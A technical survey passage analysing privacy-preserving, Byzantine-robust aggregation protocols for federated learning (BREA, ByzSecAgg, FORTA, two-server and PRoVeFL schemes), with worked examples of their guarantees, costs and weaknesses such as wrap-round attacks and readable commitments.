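The protocol gives no comparable guarantee that the sum is correct. A malicious client can submit an enormous update, leave out a mask so that the total becomes meaningless, or send false pieces in step 5. Bonawitz and colleagues state that they prove only the privacy of honest clients' inputs. The simple attack on averaging therefore works again, and the server can no longer stop it by rejecting long updates, because all masked updates look equally random. In 2017, even one proof that a client's values were within the permitted range would have required more resources than the rest of the protocol.

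### A two-part test

Suppose a trusted outsider collected the updates, ran Multi-Krum and gave the server only the resulting average. The model would have Multi-Krum's protection, and the server would see nothing except the result. A protocol that replaces this outsider without loss has to meet two conditions:

1. Robustness: the output equals Multi-Krum on the submitted updates, whatever up to f malicious clients do, including cheating in the protocol itself.
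2. Privacy: a simulator could generate everything that the server and up to T colluding clients see from the output and the colluders' own updates.

A protocol that meets the first condition inherits Multi-Krum's proven error bounds, along with its weakness against attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a guarantee for Multi-Krum in 2022, in terms of the honest diameter. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, nevertheless object that earlier private protocols rely on Multi-Krum, which they say has no theoretical guarantee. Bareilles and colleagues have since bounded Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient.

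The first condition makes sense only if each client commits to one update for the whole round. Otherwise an attacker could use 1.0 while the clients compute distances and 1,000 when they add up the selected updates. The model would then receive 1,000 even though Multi-Krum selected the update based on 1.0.

Arithmetic that wraps round can also distort the distances the rule compares. With p = 101, the squared distance between 5 and 50 is 2,025, which wraps round to 5, while the squared distance between 5 and 2 is 9. An attacker at 50 would therefore seem closer to the client at 5 than the client at 2 does. A sound protocol needs a large enough p and some way to stop clients from submitting values outside the permitted range.

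Distances need many more bits than sums. The sum of 100 16-bit entries fits into 23 bits, whereas a squared distance over 10 million such entries can need 56. Coarser rounding would save space, but the protocol would then apply Multi-Krum to less accurate updates. *FORTA* (2025), a Krum-based protocol, describes the same trade-off, in which a small range of numbers risks reconstruction errors and a large one adds overhead.

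The second condition rules out revealing any extra information, even if it seems harmless. Suppose Multi-Krum receives updates from three clients, selects the updates 2 and 5, and returns their average, 3.5. From 3.5 alone, a simulator cannot compute that the three updates lie 3, 4 and 7 apart, or which two clients the rule selected. A protocol that shows the server either fact violates the condition, even if it hides everything else.

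Several published protocols deliberately adopt a weaker standard. Egger and Bitar require that

I(g₁, …, gₙ ; O | D, F) = 0

Here g₁, …, gₙ are the updates, O is everything the server observes, F is the output, and D contains the distances between the updates. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that a server that already knows the distances and the output learns nothing more about the updates from the protocol. The guarantee is exact, but it treats the distances as public. In this scheme, D also includes the distances between nearest-neighbour mixtures, and the privacy model assumes that the server does not collude with clients.

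### Why a combination is possible in principle

Secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that Andrew Yao founded in the 1980s, lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. Secure aggregation is the special case in which the function is a sum. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, notes that researchers have known for decades how to compute any function securely, even when some parties are malicious.

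One way to do this is to calculate with Shamir pieces. The line 2 + 30x gave the three clients the pieces 32, 62 and 92 of the update 2. Suppose client 2 shares its update, 5, with the line 5 + 80x. After wrapping round at 101, the pieces are 85, 64 and 43. Each client subtracts its piece of the first update from its piece of the second and squares the result:

| Client | Piece of 2 | Piece of 5 | Difference | Square |
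|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 85 | 53 | 82 |
| 2 | 62 | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 92 | 43 | 52 | 78 |

The differences lie on the line 3 + 50x, so they are pieces of 3. The squares lie on a parabola whose value at x = 0 is the square of 3. For any parabola, that value is three times the first point, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 246 − 12 + 78 = 312, which wraps round to 9, the correct squared distance between the updates 2 and 5. The masked messages would have given 81. The clients have computed the correct distance without showing either update to anyone else.

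Squaring turned a line into a parabola, so recovering the result took three pieces instead of two. In general, one multiplication raises the number of pieces needed from T + 1 to 2T + 1. Before multiplying again, the clients exchange fresh pieces to bring the degree back down. They must also add random pieces of zero before revealing a product, because the parabola's other coefficients could reveal more than the distance. Any calculation on numbers of a fixed size can be built from additions and multiplications, so the clients could compute all of Multi-Krum this way, including the ranking of the scores, and reveal only the final average.

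The need for 2T + 1 pieces means that fewer than half the parties may be corrupt. The same limit appears in the general theory of *full security*, which means that the parties always obtain the correct result and nobody can stop them. *On the power of an honest majority in three party computation* cites Richard Cleve's 1986 result that full security is impossible in general without an honest majority, and Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or's 1989 result that an honest majority is enough for any function if the parties have a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone.

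Multi-Krum already needs an honest majority, since its original guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. But clients that follow the protocol while secretly sharing what they see also threaten privacy, and these may not be among the f that attack the model. Without an honest majority, some protocols can still keep the inputs private, but a malicious party can abort the computation. An attacker who aborts every round prevents the model from training, so such a protocol fails the robustness condition.

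An honest majority is a reasonable assumption for a consortium of hospitals that know one another. It is harder to justify for phones, because the server relays all their messages, chooses who takes part and could fill a round with fake devices. Phones that drop out also reduce the number of pieces available.

The other obstacle is the amount of data each client must send. The masking protocol splits only short keys and seeds, but general protocols based on secret sharing split the whole update into pieces that are each as long as the update itself. With 100 clients and 10 million parameters at 32 bits each, every client would send about 4 gigabytes of pieces per round, compared with 40 megabytes for the update alone. Kairouz and colleagues note that most practical systems of this kind serve organisations, or pass the computation to a few servers that must not collude.

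Ranking the scores is also difficult, because a comparison that takes one step on ordinary numbers takes many additions and multiplications on hidden ones. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparisons on encrypted data still require heavy computation. Some protocols therefore reveal the distances to the server, which can then sort them and select clients without cryptography. However, this leaks information that the privacy condition requires to stay hidden.

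A protocol that met both conditions would still give the server the average of the selected updates. Because the simulator receives this average as an input, the test does not limit what the average reveals about the selected clients.

### How researchers have stated the problem

In their survey of open problems, Kairouz and colleagues wrote that secure aggregation was designed for sums, whereas many robust rules use non-linear operations, and that nobody yet knew whether the two were "efficiently compatible". The open question was about efficiency, since the same survey says that any function can be computed securely. The survey also treats what a result reveals as a separate problem from how the parties carry out the computation.

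The survey mentions one partial success with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A server can approximate it with a few rounds of secure aggregation. In each round, the server announces an estimate, each client weights its update according to its distance from that estimate, and the server uses the weighted sum to improve the estimate. However, a malicious client could lie about its weight. This method doesn't work for Multi-Krum because a client can measure its distance from a public estimate but can't compute its Krum score without other clients' hidden updates.

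Later papers often describe the conflict as more absolute. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, Güler and Avestimehr (2020) write that robustness requires the server to obtain individual updates in the clear. Yet the server in their own protocol does not need them, because it selects clients using distances that the clients compute on secret pieces. *FORTA* likewise says that resilience requires visibility into updates, then presents a protocol meant to provide both resilience and privacy. Egger and Bitar call the two aims "contradictory in nature" but combine them in a scheme that reveals distances.

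*CQSA* (2026), which proposes secure aggregation using quantum communication, calls Krum and Multi-Krum incompatible with secure aggregation because they need plaintext updates. This is true when updates are masked, but not for secure computation in general. Kasyap and colleagues say that existing protocols face a "fundamental trade-off" between privacy, integrity and verifiability (clients' ability to check the server's work). Their multi-server system is meant to achieve all three if at least one server is honest.

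General multi-party computation with an honest majority and a broadcast channel already meets both conditions of the test, so no theorem could support the strongest of these claims. The papers describe a practical difficulty, which is that the protocols known so far are slow, need extra trusted parties or reveal additional information.

Robustness provably conflicts with a different kind of privacy, local differential privacy, in which each client adds random noise to its update before sending it to limit how much anyone can infer about its data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) cites a result that this noise and robust aggregation together cause an extra, unavoidable training error that neither causes alone. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) found a similar interaction in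 a simulation with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine. As the noise increased, a trimmed mean gave less protection.

These results do not apply to secure computation. Noise pushes honest updates further apart, whereas secure computation changes them only by rounding, so Multi-Krum would select the same updates as it would if they were visible and rounded the same way. The conflict returns if clients also add noise to limit what the final average reveals.

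## Running Multi-Krum on secret-shared updates with one server

BREA (Byzantine-resilient secure aggregation) extends the distance calculation on Shamir pieces into a complete protocol for Multi-Krum. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So et al., 2020) presented it as the first such protocol with a single server. The clients compute on their pieces, and the server uses the results to recover the distances, select clients, and obtain the sum of the selected clients' updates.

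### Rounding and sharing the updates

BREA first converts each update to integers. The client multiplies every entry by a constant q and randomly rounds the result up or down, with probabilities chosen so that the rounding adds no bias. With q = 1,024, the entry 0.3 becomes 307.2, which the client rounds to 307 with probability 0.8 and to 308 with probability 0.2. The rounding noise has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2q) per entry, or about 0.0005 for this q. The client then adds the prime p to each negative integer, so −3 becomes p − 3.

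In the second phase, client i hides its rounded update Vᵢ in a random polynomial of degree T,

fᵢ(x) = Vᵢ + r₁x + … + r_T x^T

and sends the piece fᵢ(k) to client k. Each r is a random vector as long as the update.

A malicious client could send pieces that don't lie on one polynomial, and different groups of clients would then recover different updates. BREA prevents this with Paul Feldman's 1987 method for verifiable secret sharing. For each coefficient a of its polynomial, the client broadcasts a commitment, ψᵃ modulo a second prime λ, where the powers of ψ repeat only after p steps. Multiplying powers of ψ adds their exponents, so each recipient can check its piece against the commitments without knowing the coefficients.

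Suppose p = 101, λ = 607 and ψ = 64, and a client shares the update 2 using the line 2 + 30x. It broadcasts the commitments 64² = 454 and 64³⁰ = 601, both modulo 607. Client 1 receives the piece 32, the line's value at x = 1. It checks that 64³² and the product of the commitments, 454 × 601, both equal 311 modulo 607. If the piece had been 33, the first value would have been 480, and client 1 would have rejected the piece.

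The clients later compute both the distances and the sum from the same pieces, so an attacker cannot submit one update for scoring and another for averaging.

### Computing distances and correcting false reports

In the third phase, client k takes its pieces of every two updates Vᵢ and Vⱼ and sends the server ‖fᵢ(k) − fⱼ(k)‖². With 40 clients, each one sends 780 such numbers. Let Δ be Vᵢ − Vⱼ, and let ρₜ be the difference between the two clients' random vectors rₜ. The number that client k sends is then the value at x = k of

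h(x) = ‖Δ + ρ₁x + … + ρ_T x^T‖² = ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨Δ, ρ₁⟩x + … + ‖ρ_T‖² x^(2T)

The highest power comes from multiplying x^T by x^T, so h has degree 2T, and 2T + 1 correct values determine it. Its constant term is the squared distance between the updates.

In the fourth phase, the server recovers h even though some clients may report false values. It can do this because the values of a polynomial at many points form a Reed–Solomon code, which is a type of error-correcting code. For the updates 2 and 5, shared with the lines 2 + 30x and 5 + 80x, h is 9 + 98x + 76x² modulo 101. Five honest clients would report 82, 4, 78, 1 and 76. If client 3 reports 50 instead of 78, a server that used only the first three reports would get a squared distance of 82. But h still passes through four of the five reports, and no other parabola does, so the server can recover h and the correct squared distance, 9.

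In general, suppose that D of the n clients have dropped out and up to f of the others lie. The true polynomial passes through at least n − D − f reports. Any rival that passes through as many must match at least n − D − 2f honest reports, where it agrees with h. Two different polynomials of degree 2T agree at no more than 2T points, so there is no rival if

n ≥ 2f + D + 2T + 1

The server then has all the distances in the clear and selects m clients. Although So and colleagues call the rule Multi-Krum, they describe the iterated procedure from 2017.

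In the last phase, the server announces the selected clients. Every client then adds up the pieces it holds of the selected clients' updates and sends the total to the server. These totals lie on a polynomial of degree T whose constant term is the sum of the selected updates. Honest clients can refuse to reply if the server's list is too short, for example if it names only one client.

### How many clients BREA needs

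The iterated procedure requires n − m > 2f + 2, which is the same as n ≥ 2f + m + 3. Together with the decoding condition, this gives

n ≥ 2f + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

So and colleagues write N for n and A for f. Their main experiment had 40 clients, with f = 12, T = 7 and m = 13. The right-hand side is then 25 + max(15, D + 14), which equals 40 for D = 0 or 1. The experiment therefore meets the condition exactly and allows at most one dropout.

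Even that dropout is safe only if the client has already shared its update. If it leaves earlier, the server scores 39 updates, and 39 − 13 = 26 is no longer greater than 2f + 2. Scoring the updates only once would remove this problem and let the server average up to n − f updates instead of 13.

The condition also treats clients that attack the model and clients that pool their pieces as separate groups. With T = 7, any eight clients can recover every update, so the experiment's 12 attackers, who may coordinate under the usual Byzantine model, could have done so. Protecting the updates from the attackers requires T ≥ f, which means n ≥ 4f + D + 1. With no dropouts, 40 clients can then tolerate nine attackers and 100 clients can tolerate 24, half of the 48 that Krum tolerates when the server sees the updates.

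### Updates that wrap round

The commitments prove that the pieces are consistent, but they do not limit the size of an update's entries. In their experiments, So and colleagues used p = 2³² − 5 and q = 1,024, so the server recovers a squared distance correctly only if it is below about 2,048. They assume that p is large enough, but malicious clients can send updates that push the distance past this limit.

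An attacker can use the wrap-round to hide a large change, because

65,535² + 361² + 27² + 4² = 2³² − 5

The attacker takes an ordinary rounded update and adds these four numbers to four of its entries. The change has a squared length of exactly p, which wraps round to zero. In the original units, the first entry moves by 64.

The change still affects the distances slightly, because honest updates differ in those four entries. In a model with a million parameters and noise of 0.001 per entry, two honest updates have a squared distance of about 2. The attack typically changes the attacker's distances by less than 0.2, so Multi-Krum would score the update much like an honest one. Without wrap-round, an attacker with the same score could move a single entry by only about 1.

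A larger prime p does not solve this, because the hidden change grows with the square root of p. The protocol would need each client to prove that its entries are within range.

### What the experiments tested

In the main test, 40 clients with 1,500 images each trained a convolutional network on MNIST in batches of 500. With 12 attackers, BREA's accuracy and speed were close to those of federated averaging without attackers, while federated averaging with 12 attackers diverged. BREA did about as well on CIFAR-10 with a model of around a million parameters.

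So and colleagues also tested BREA on clients with very different data. They sorted the MNIST images by digit and gave each of 100 clients two blocks of different digits. With f = T = 20 and m = 50, BREA again performed comparably to federated averaging without attackers.

In the 40-client comparison, federated averaging also used only 13 clients per round, chosen at random. The test therefore does not show how much BREA loses by discarding the other honest clients.

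The attackers sent vectors drawn uniformly from all possible values, which is one of the easiest attacks to detect. None of them sent an update close to the honest ones or used the wrap-round deliberately. The random vectors also break the assumption about range, so their distances are random numbers. Under the paper's conversion rule, the server would read about half of these distances as negative, which would give the attackers the lowest scores. The good results suggest that the software handled large distances differently.

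### What BREA costs

With 40 clients and a million parameters at 32 bits each, a client in BREA sends 156 megabytes of pieces. Each client also computes 780 distances between vectors with a million entries, which only the server does in ordinary Multi-Krum.

For n clients and a model with d parameters, So and colleagues put each client's traffic at order dn + n² and its computation at order dn log²n + dn². The server receives on the order of dn + n³ numbers. The n³ term arises because each client reports about n²/2 distances. With 1,000 clients, the server receives about 500 million distances.

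A generalised version of BREA packs K distances into one polynomial, which reduces these reports by a factor of K. The server then needs 3K + 2T − 2 correct values to decode each polynomial, instead of 2T + 1. In the 100-client experiment, K could have been at most 7 with no dropouts. In the 40-client experiment, no packing would have been possible.

These estimates leave out the commitments, which may add the most overhead. A client broadcasts T + 1 commitments for every entry of its update, or 8 million when T = 7 and d is a million. To check the pieces from 39 other clients, it computes about 300 million powers modulo λ.

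### Testing the privacy claim

So and colleagues state that neither the server nor any group of up to T clients can compute another client's update. Their proof covers what T colluding clients receive from each other client, but not what the server receives, and they explicitly exclude collusion between the server and clients. In every round, the server also learns all pairwise distances between the clients' updates, which show how the updates lie relative to one another.

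The commitments undermine the claim more directly. They hide an entry a only if nobody can compute a from ψᵃ, which is the discrete logarithm problem. This is infeasible if a could be any of 2²⁵⁶ numbers, but p = 2³² − 5 leaves only about 4.3 billion. A standard method called baby-step giant-step needs only about 2¹⁶ steps:

1. Store the powers of ψ from 0 to 65,535 in a table.
2. Multiply the commitment repeatedly by ψ^(−65,536) until the result appears in the table.
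3. Add 65,536 for each multiplication to the exponent in the table. The total is a.

A larger λ makes each multiplication slower but does not add any steps.

Honest updates are even easier to read because their entries are small. If they lie between −1 and 1, rounding with q = 1,024 leaves 2,049 possible values, so a table of 2,049 powers is enough to look up every entry. In the small example, the first powers of 64 are 1, 64 and 454, so the commitment 454 reveals that the update is 2. A larger p would not prevent this, since the entries would still be small.

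The clients broadcast their commitments, so with these settings the server or any single client could read every honest update. No paper appears to have pointed this out. Feldman's method works well when the secret is a long random number, such as a key. For model updates, the commitment has to include an extra random number, as in Torben Pedersen's 1991 scheme, or cover many entries at once.

### ByzSecAgg: shorter pieces and smaller commitments

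*ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) reduces both the length of the pieces and the number of commitments. Each client cuts its update into K parts and uses them as the first K coefficients of one polynomial, with T random vectors as the remaining coefficients, so each piece is d/K entries long. With this method, called ramp sharing, T clients still learn nothing about the update, but recovering it takes K + T pieces instead of T + 1.

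Ramp sharing makes the distance harder to compute. Suppose K = 2, and let a and b be the two parts of the difference between two updates, each a single number. Squaring a + bx puts a² and b² in different coefficients, and the random terms of the full polynomial would also mix with b². Each client therefore shares its update a second time with the parts in reverse order. The product of the two polynomials begins

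(a + bx + …)(b + ax + …) = ab + (a² + b²)x + …

and the coefficient of x is the squared distance. The random terms start at x², so they do not affect it.

The product has degree 2(K + T − 1), and the condition on the number of clients becomes

n ≥ 2f + D + max(2K + 2T − 1, m + 3)

Here D reduces both terms, which fixes BREA's failure to account for clients that leave before sharing. A larger K makes the pieces shorter, but the scheme then tolerates fewer attackers, colluders and dropouts. In BREA's 40-client experiment, K could only be 1, so the pieces would have been no shorter.

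The savings are much greater with many clients. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues consider 1,000 clients and a model with 21.8 million parameters, with f = T = 100 and D = 200. K can then be as high as 200, and their formulas give these loads per round:

| Quantity | BREA | ByzSecAgg, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers each client sends | 21.8 billion | 220 million |
| Numbers the server receives | 6.8 billion | 454 million |
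| Commitments each client broadcasts | 2.2 billion | 998 |

ByzSecAgg needs so few commitments because one commitment covers a whole part of the update. For a part with entries w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, it is

g^(w₁ + βw₂ + β²w₃ + …)

where g is a public number and β is secret. A trusted authority chooses β and publishes only the powers of g that clients need. Anyone who learned β could make one commitment fit two different updates.

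An attacker trying to read a commitment by trial and error would have to guess all the entries in a part, 109,000 in this example. This prevents the table attack on BREA. But the commitment contains no extra random number, so anyone who can guess a whole part can confirm the guess. For example, a part that is all zeros always gives the commitment 1.

Counting numbers instead of bytes also understates the loads. The security of the commitments requires p to be at least 2^(2κ), where κ is the security level in bits. At the common level of 128, every number takes 256 bits, so each client sends about 7 gigabytes per round for an update that takes 87 megabytes at 32 bits per entry. Each client also must compute almost 500,000 distances between pieces. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues compare communication and computation using formulas and do not train a model. They expect the same accuracy as with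 BREA because the selection rule is the same.

### What the other coefficients reveal

In the 2025 journal version of *ByzSecAgg*, Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire argue that BREA reveals more than the distances, because the server recovers every coefficient of h. The extra leakage appears to matter only when the server colludes with clients.

For the updates 2 and 5, the server obtains 9 + 98x + 76x². This could be the square of 3 + 50x or of −3 − 50x, and both are equally likely. The server therefore learns that the updates are 3 apart, but not which one is larger. The same argument works for longer updates, because rotating all the updates around the average of the selected ones, and the random vectors in the same way around the average of the selected updates' random vectors, changes neither the coefficients nor the sum that the server receives.

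Suppose the server colludes with client 1, whose pieces of the two updates, 32 and 85, differ by 53. Only the line 3 + 50x passes through 53 at x = 1, so they learn that the second update is larger. With T colluding clients and longer updates, the server typically gets T linear equations about the difference between any two honest updates. These equations accumulate over many rounds, although a model with a million parameters has far more unknowns.

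ByzSecAgg hides these coefficients with noise. Each client also secret-shares random polynomials that have a zero coefficient where the squared distance appears. The clients add their shares of these polynomials to their distance reports, which randomizes every other coefficient and leaves the distance unchanged.

The 2023 version omits this noise when K = 1, while the 2025 version includes it and so protects privacy more strongly. The 2025 version's stated guarantee is narrower, however, because its definition of privacy considers the server and the colluding clients separately, while the 2023 definition covers a server that colludes with up to T clients.

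### FORTA: sharing over real numbers

BREA and ByzSecAgg have to round updates and choose a large enough prime. *FORTA*, from July 2025, avoids both by secret-sharing the original real numbers. Its polynomials have complex coefficients drawn from a normal distribution, and the clients receive the polynomials' values at n equally spaced points on the unit circle. The server recovers results with a discrete Fourier transform code, which works like a Reed–Solomon code but is affected by floating-point errors.

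These pieces hide the update only approximately. In FORTA, they are centred on the update, so a client that averages the pieces it holds over many similar rounds gradually removes the noise. Larger random coefficients in FORTA hide the update better but leave fewer digits of precision for it. BREA avoids the averaging problem because a single piece is equally likely to be any number, whatever the update is.

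A bigger problem is that the clients send the server differences between pieces instead of squared distances. The server decodes each full vector Vᵢ − Vⱼ and only then computes its length. Later it also receives the sum of the m selected updates. For any client i, it can calculate

Vᵢ = (1/m) · [Σ Vⱼ + Σ (Vᵢ − Vⱼ)], with both sums over the selected clients j

Suppose the updates are 2, 5 and 9, and the server selects the first two. It has their sum, 7, and their difference, 3, so it can work out that they are 2 and 5. The third is 4 more than the second, so it is 9. An honest-but-curious server, which FORTA is meant to protect against, can recover every update this way.

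Sending differences instead of squared distances reduces the number of clients required, because the polynomials have degree T instead of 2T. The server then needs n ≥ 2f + T + 1 clients to correct f false reports. The experiments used 30 clients, the minimum for f = 10 and T = 9. Squared distances would have required 39. As in BREA's main test, there were enough attackers to recover every update by pooling their pieces, since ten pieces are enough when T = 9.

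Floating-point errors also give attackers a new opening. A malicious client can make small changes to its reports that look like rounding errors, so the decoder misses them and the distances come out slightly wrong. FORTA therefore counts how often the decoder flags each client and converts the counts into weights λᵢ that add up to 1. The new score is

λᵢ · s(i) + (1 − λᵢ) · s₀

where s(i) is the Krum score and s₀ is the lowest Krum score divided by n − f − 2. Frequently flagged clients keep most of their original score, while the scores of the others move closer to s₀.

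This helps against clients that falsify their reports, but not against a client that poisons its update and then follows the protocol. FORTA also has no commitments, so a malicious client can send inconsistent pieces. The honest clients that receive these pieces then send reports containing errors, and the decoder may flag them instead of the malicious client.

The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar data on every client. The attackers added noise to their updates or scaled them up, and also corrupted pieces. The modified rule was more accurate than ordinary Krum, and both did better than federated averaging. The correction is well suited to these attacks, but the tests did not include malicious updates designed to stay close to the honest ones.

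### Private nearest-neighbour mixing

None of these protocols solves the problem of honest clients with unusual data. In June 2025, Egger and Bitar proposed a private version of nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours before the server applies a robust rule.

The server can find each client's neighbours from the distances. It then needs sums of updates over sets that it has chosen, and Egger and Bitar keep these sets hidden from the clients. For this they use private information retrieval, a technique for requesting data without revealing which data is wanted. With secret-shared updates, it can work as follows:

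1. The server gives each update Vᵢ a weight aᵢ and sends the clients pieces of the weights, using polynomials of degree T.
2. Each client multiplies its piece of every weight by its piece of the matching update and adds up the products.
3. The client adds its piece of a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. The clients create this polynomial from randomness that they share.
4. The server decodes the replies and obtains Σ aᵢVᵢ, the weighted sum it wanted.

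The replies lie on a polynomial of degree 2T, as the squared distances do in BREA. In the notation used here, the scheme requires

n > max(3f, 2(T + f))

The first term is the classical requirement for perfectly secure verifiable sharing without a computational assumption such as the hardness of discrete logarithms. The second is required to decode such a polynomial when f replies are false. With T = 7, 40 clients can tolerate 12 attackers, as in BREA's experiment. If T has to equal f, the limit is again nine attackers.

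The server also learns the distances between the mixtures, but these add nothing to what it already knows. The difference between two mixtures is a weighted sum of updates whose weights add up to zero, and for any such weights

‖Σ aᵢVᵢ‖² = −½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

The server can therefore calculate these distances from the original ones. It could choose which mixtures to average without further help from the clients and then retrieve only the final weighted sum.

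Hiding the selection also makes attacks harder to tune. BREA, ByzSecAgg and FORTA announce the selected clients, so attackers learn in every round whether their updates were accepted. With private retrieval, they have to infer this from the new model. But honest clients can no longer see and refuse a request for a single update, so the server must follow the protocol or prove its request is valid. The scheme also loses its privacy guarantee if the server colludes with a client, which could give the server the shared randomness that hides the other coefficients of the replies.

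Egger and Bitar tested the scheme under four attacks and found that it outperformed earlier private methods when clients had different data. They defer the proofs of its guarantees.

To reduce the traffic, they also combine the scheme with zero-order estimation. Each client measures how its loss changes when the model moves slightly in random directions, instead of computing a full gradient. All clients derive the directions from the same seed, so an update needs only one number per direction. With 1,000 directions, a piece of an update for a million-parameter model shrinks from a million numbers to 1,000. The estimate is noisier than a full gradient, so training may need more rounds.

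## Several servers, encryption, validity proofs and grouping

In BREA and its successors, clients exchange pieces of every update and compute the distances themselves. Researchers have tried four ways to spare them this work: splitting the server's job between organisations that do not collude, computing on encrypted updates, having each client prove something about its own update, and summing updates in small groups before comparing the sums. Only the first two can run Multi-Krum on individual updates.

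### Two servers that do not collude

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) replaces the single server with two. Each client sends a random vector to one server and its update minus that vector to the other. Each share looks random on its own, but the two add up to the update.

The servers compute distances with a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Before the round, they prepare shares of a random number a and of its square. Suppose two clients have sent shares of the updates 2 and 5, and all arithmetic wraps round at 101. Each server subtracts its share of 2 from its share of 5 to get a share of the difference, 3.

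| Secret | Model server's share | Distance server's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 40 | 64 | 3 |
| a | 50 | 68 | 17 |
| a² | 30 | 57 | 87 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of the difference and shows the other the result. The two results add up to e = 3 − 17 = −14, which reveals nothing about the 3 because a is random. The square they want is

3² = (e + a)² = e² + 2ea + a²

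Both servers have e, so each can turn its shares of a and a² into a share of this sum. The model server gets 196 − 28 · 50 + 30, which wraps round to 38. The distance server gets −28 · 68 + 57, which wraps round to 72. The model server sends 38 to the distance server, which adds its own 72 to get 110, or 9 after wrapping round.

Once the distance server has every distance, it runs Multi-Krum and gives each selected client a weight of 1 and every other client a weight of 0. It also splits these weights into shares, so the model server never learns which clients were selected. The servers multiply the weights by the updates the same way as before, and the model server learns only the final sum. The result is exactly the same as Multi-Krum's. As in BREA, a client cannot switch updates between scoring and averaging.

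The distance server learns all the distances between updates and which updates are selected. He et al. prove that it learns nothing else about the updates, provided that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude. A dishonest distance server could give a single client the weight 1. The model server, which sees only shares of the weights, would then publish that client's update as the new average. In BREA, honest clients can refuse a request that selects only one client.

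Clients can drop out freely, since their shares do not depend on one another, and each client uploads at most about twice as much as without protection. Traffic between the servers is a bigger problem, because the published method exchanges two masked vectors for each pair of clients. With 100 clients and a million parameters at 32 bits, each server sends the other about 40 gigabytes per round, which takes over five minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The test that found moderate overhead used only five clients, who form 10 pairs, compared with 4,950 pairs for 100 clients.

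The servers can avoid most of this traffic by masking each update once instead of masking each difference, which lets them reuse the 100 masked vectors for all 4,950 pairs. They then need prepared shares of the inner products between the masks, but each server sends only about 400 megabytes.

He and colleagues also say that updates need no rounding. This is true for sums but not for distances, which require multiplication and can come out wrong when fractions wrap round. For example, the shares 7 and 3.5 add up to 10.5, which represents 0.5 modulo 10. Multiplying both shares by 0.5 gives a total of 5.25 instead of 0.25. With whole numbers, the error would be a multiple of 10 and would disappear. The distance step therefore needs rounded updates, and without a range check it is open to the same wrap-round attack as BREA.

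An appendix describes a version that also hides the distances. A third server, which receives no shares of the updates, supplies the random numbers and helps the other two compare hidden values. In the pseudocode, this server records the m clients with the lowest scores and builds the list of weights, so it learns which clients were selected, although He and colleagues write that all three servers learn only Multi-Krum's output. They give no running times for this version.

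### PRoVeFL: one honest server is meant to be enough

PRoVeFL, the July 2026 system by Kasyap and colleagues, allows two or more servers and is meant to protect updates as long as one server is honest. It supports Krum, the trimmed mean and several other rules. For Krum, it works as follows:

1. The servers create a public key for encryption. Decryption requires all of them.
2. They also create an encrypted random number r that none of them knows. Each client multiplies its update by r under encryption and sends each server a different part of the result.
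3. For every pair of clients i and j and every coordinate, the servers compute and jointly decrypt r²(uᵢ − uⱼ)², where uᵢ is client i's entry in that coordinate.
4. The servers check one another's results against commitments that the clients have published. If a check fails, an honest server stops the round.
5. The servers add up the decrypted values and rank the clients. Every distance is multiplied by the same r², so the ranking is the same as Krum's.

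Unlike the two-server protocol, the fourth step protects against a server that falsifies the computation. But a single malicious server can stop every round by refusing to decrypt.

The decrypted values reveal much more than distances between whole updates. Suppose three clients have the values 2, 5 and 9 in one coordinate, and r is 10. The servers see 900, 1,600 and 4,900, whose square roots are 30, 40 and 70. Because 30 + 40 = 70, one client's value must lie between the other two, three sevenths of the way along. The servers learn this for every coordinate. If the clients with 2 and 5 collude with a server, they can use their true difference of 3 to work out that r is 10 and the third value is 9.

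Kasyap and colleagues add a small random number to each value to stop colluders from recovering r. However, the number must be small enough to leave the ranking unchanged, which makes it too small to hide r. Adding 20 to the 900, for example, changes the estimate of r only from 10 to 10.1. Their privacy proof treats each value as random because it wraps round at a large prime, but Krum could not rank the values if they did wrap round.

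The commitments are a more basic weakness. As in BREA, each commitment covers a single entry and includes no random number, so anyone can recover the entry by looking up the commitment in a table of powers. Clients publish these commitments to everyone, so other clients could read the updates even if every server were honest.

PRoVeFL's headline speeds come from a simpler task than Krum. Kasyap and colleagues compared it with Prio, a 2017 system in which clients prove to several servers that their data are within range, and ELSA, a 2023 system with two servers that limits the length of updates. All three checked only that no entry of an update exceeded a limit. With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, they took these times:

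| System | Time per client | Time per server |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | 78.3 s | 457.9 s |
| ELSA | 38.0 s | 31.4 s |
| PRoVeFL, two servers | 0.73 s | 3.52 s |

With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Krum took the servers over 100 seconds, compared with 1.46 seconds for the limit check. Krum's traffic was 0.11 gigabytes with 10 clients, 3.2 with 50 and 13.0 with 100, which matches the growth in the number of pairs of clients. With 200 clients, it was 26.2 gigabytes, only half what the same growth would give.

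In PRoVeFL's accuracy tests, Krum under encryption lost little accuracy when up to 40% of clients attacked. The attacks were a backdoor and one that Fang and colleagues had designed against the trimmed mean, so neither was designed to defeat Krum. PRoVeFL's Krum returns a single client's update, and encrypting the earlier steps cannot hide it. Averaging the m best updates, as Multi-Krum does, would be a small change because the servers can add encrypted vectors.

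### Replacing Krum with a cheaper filter

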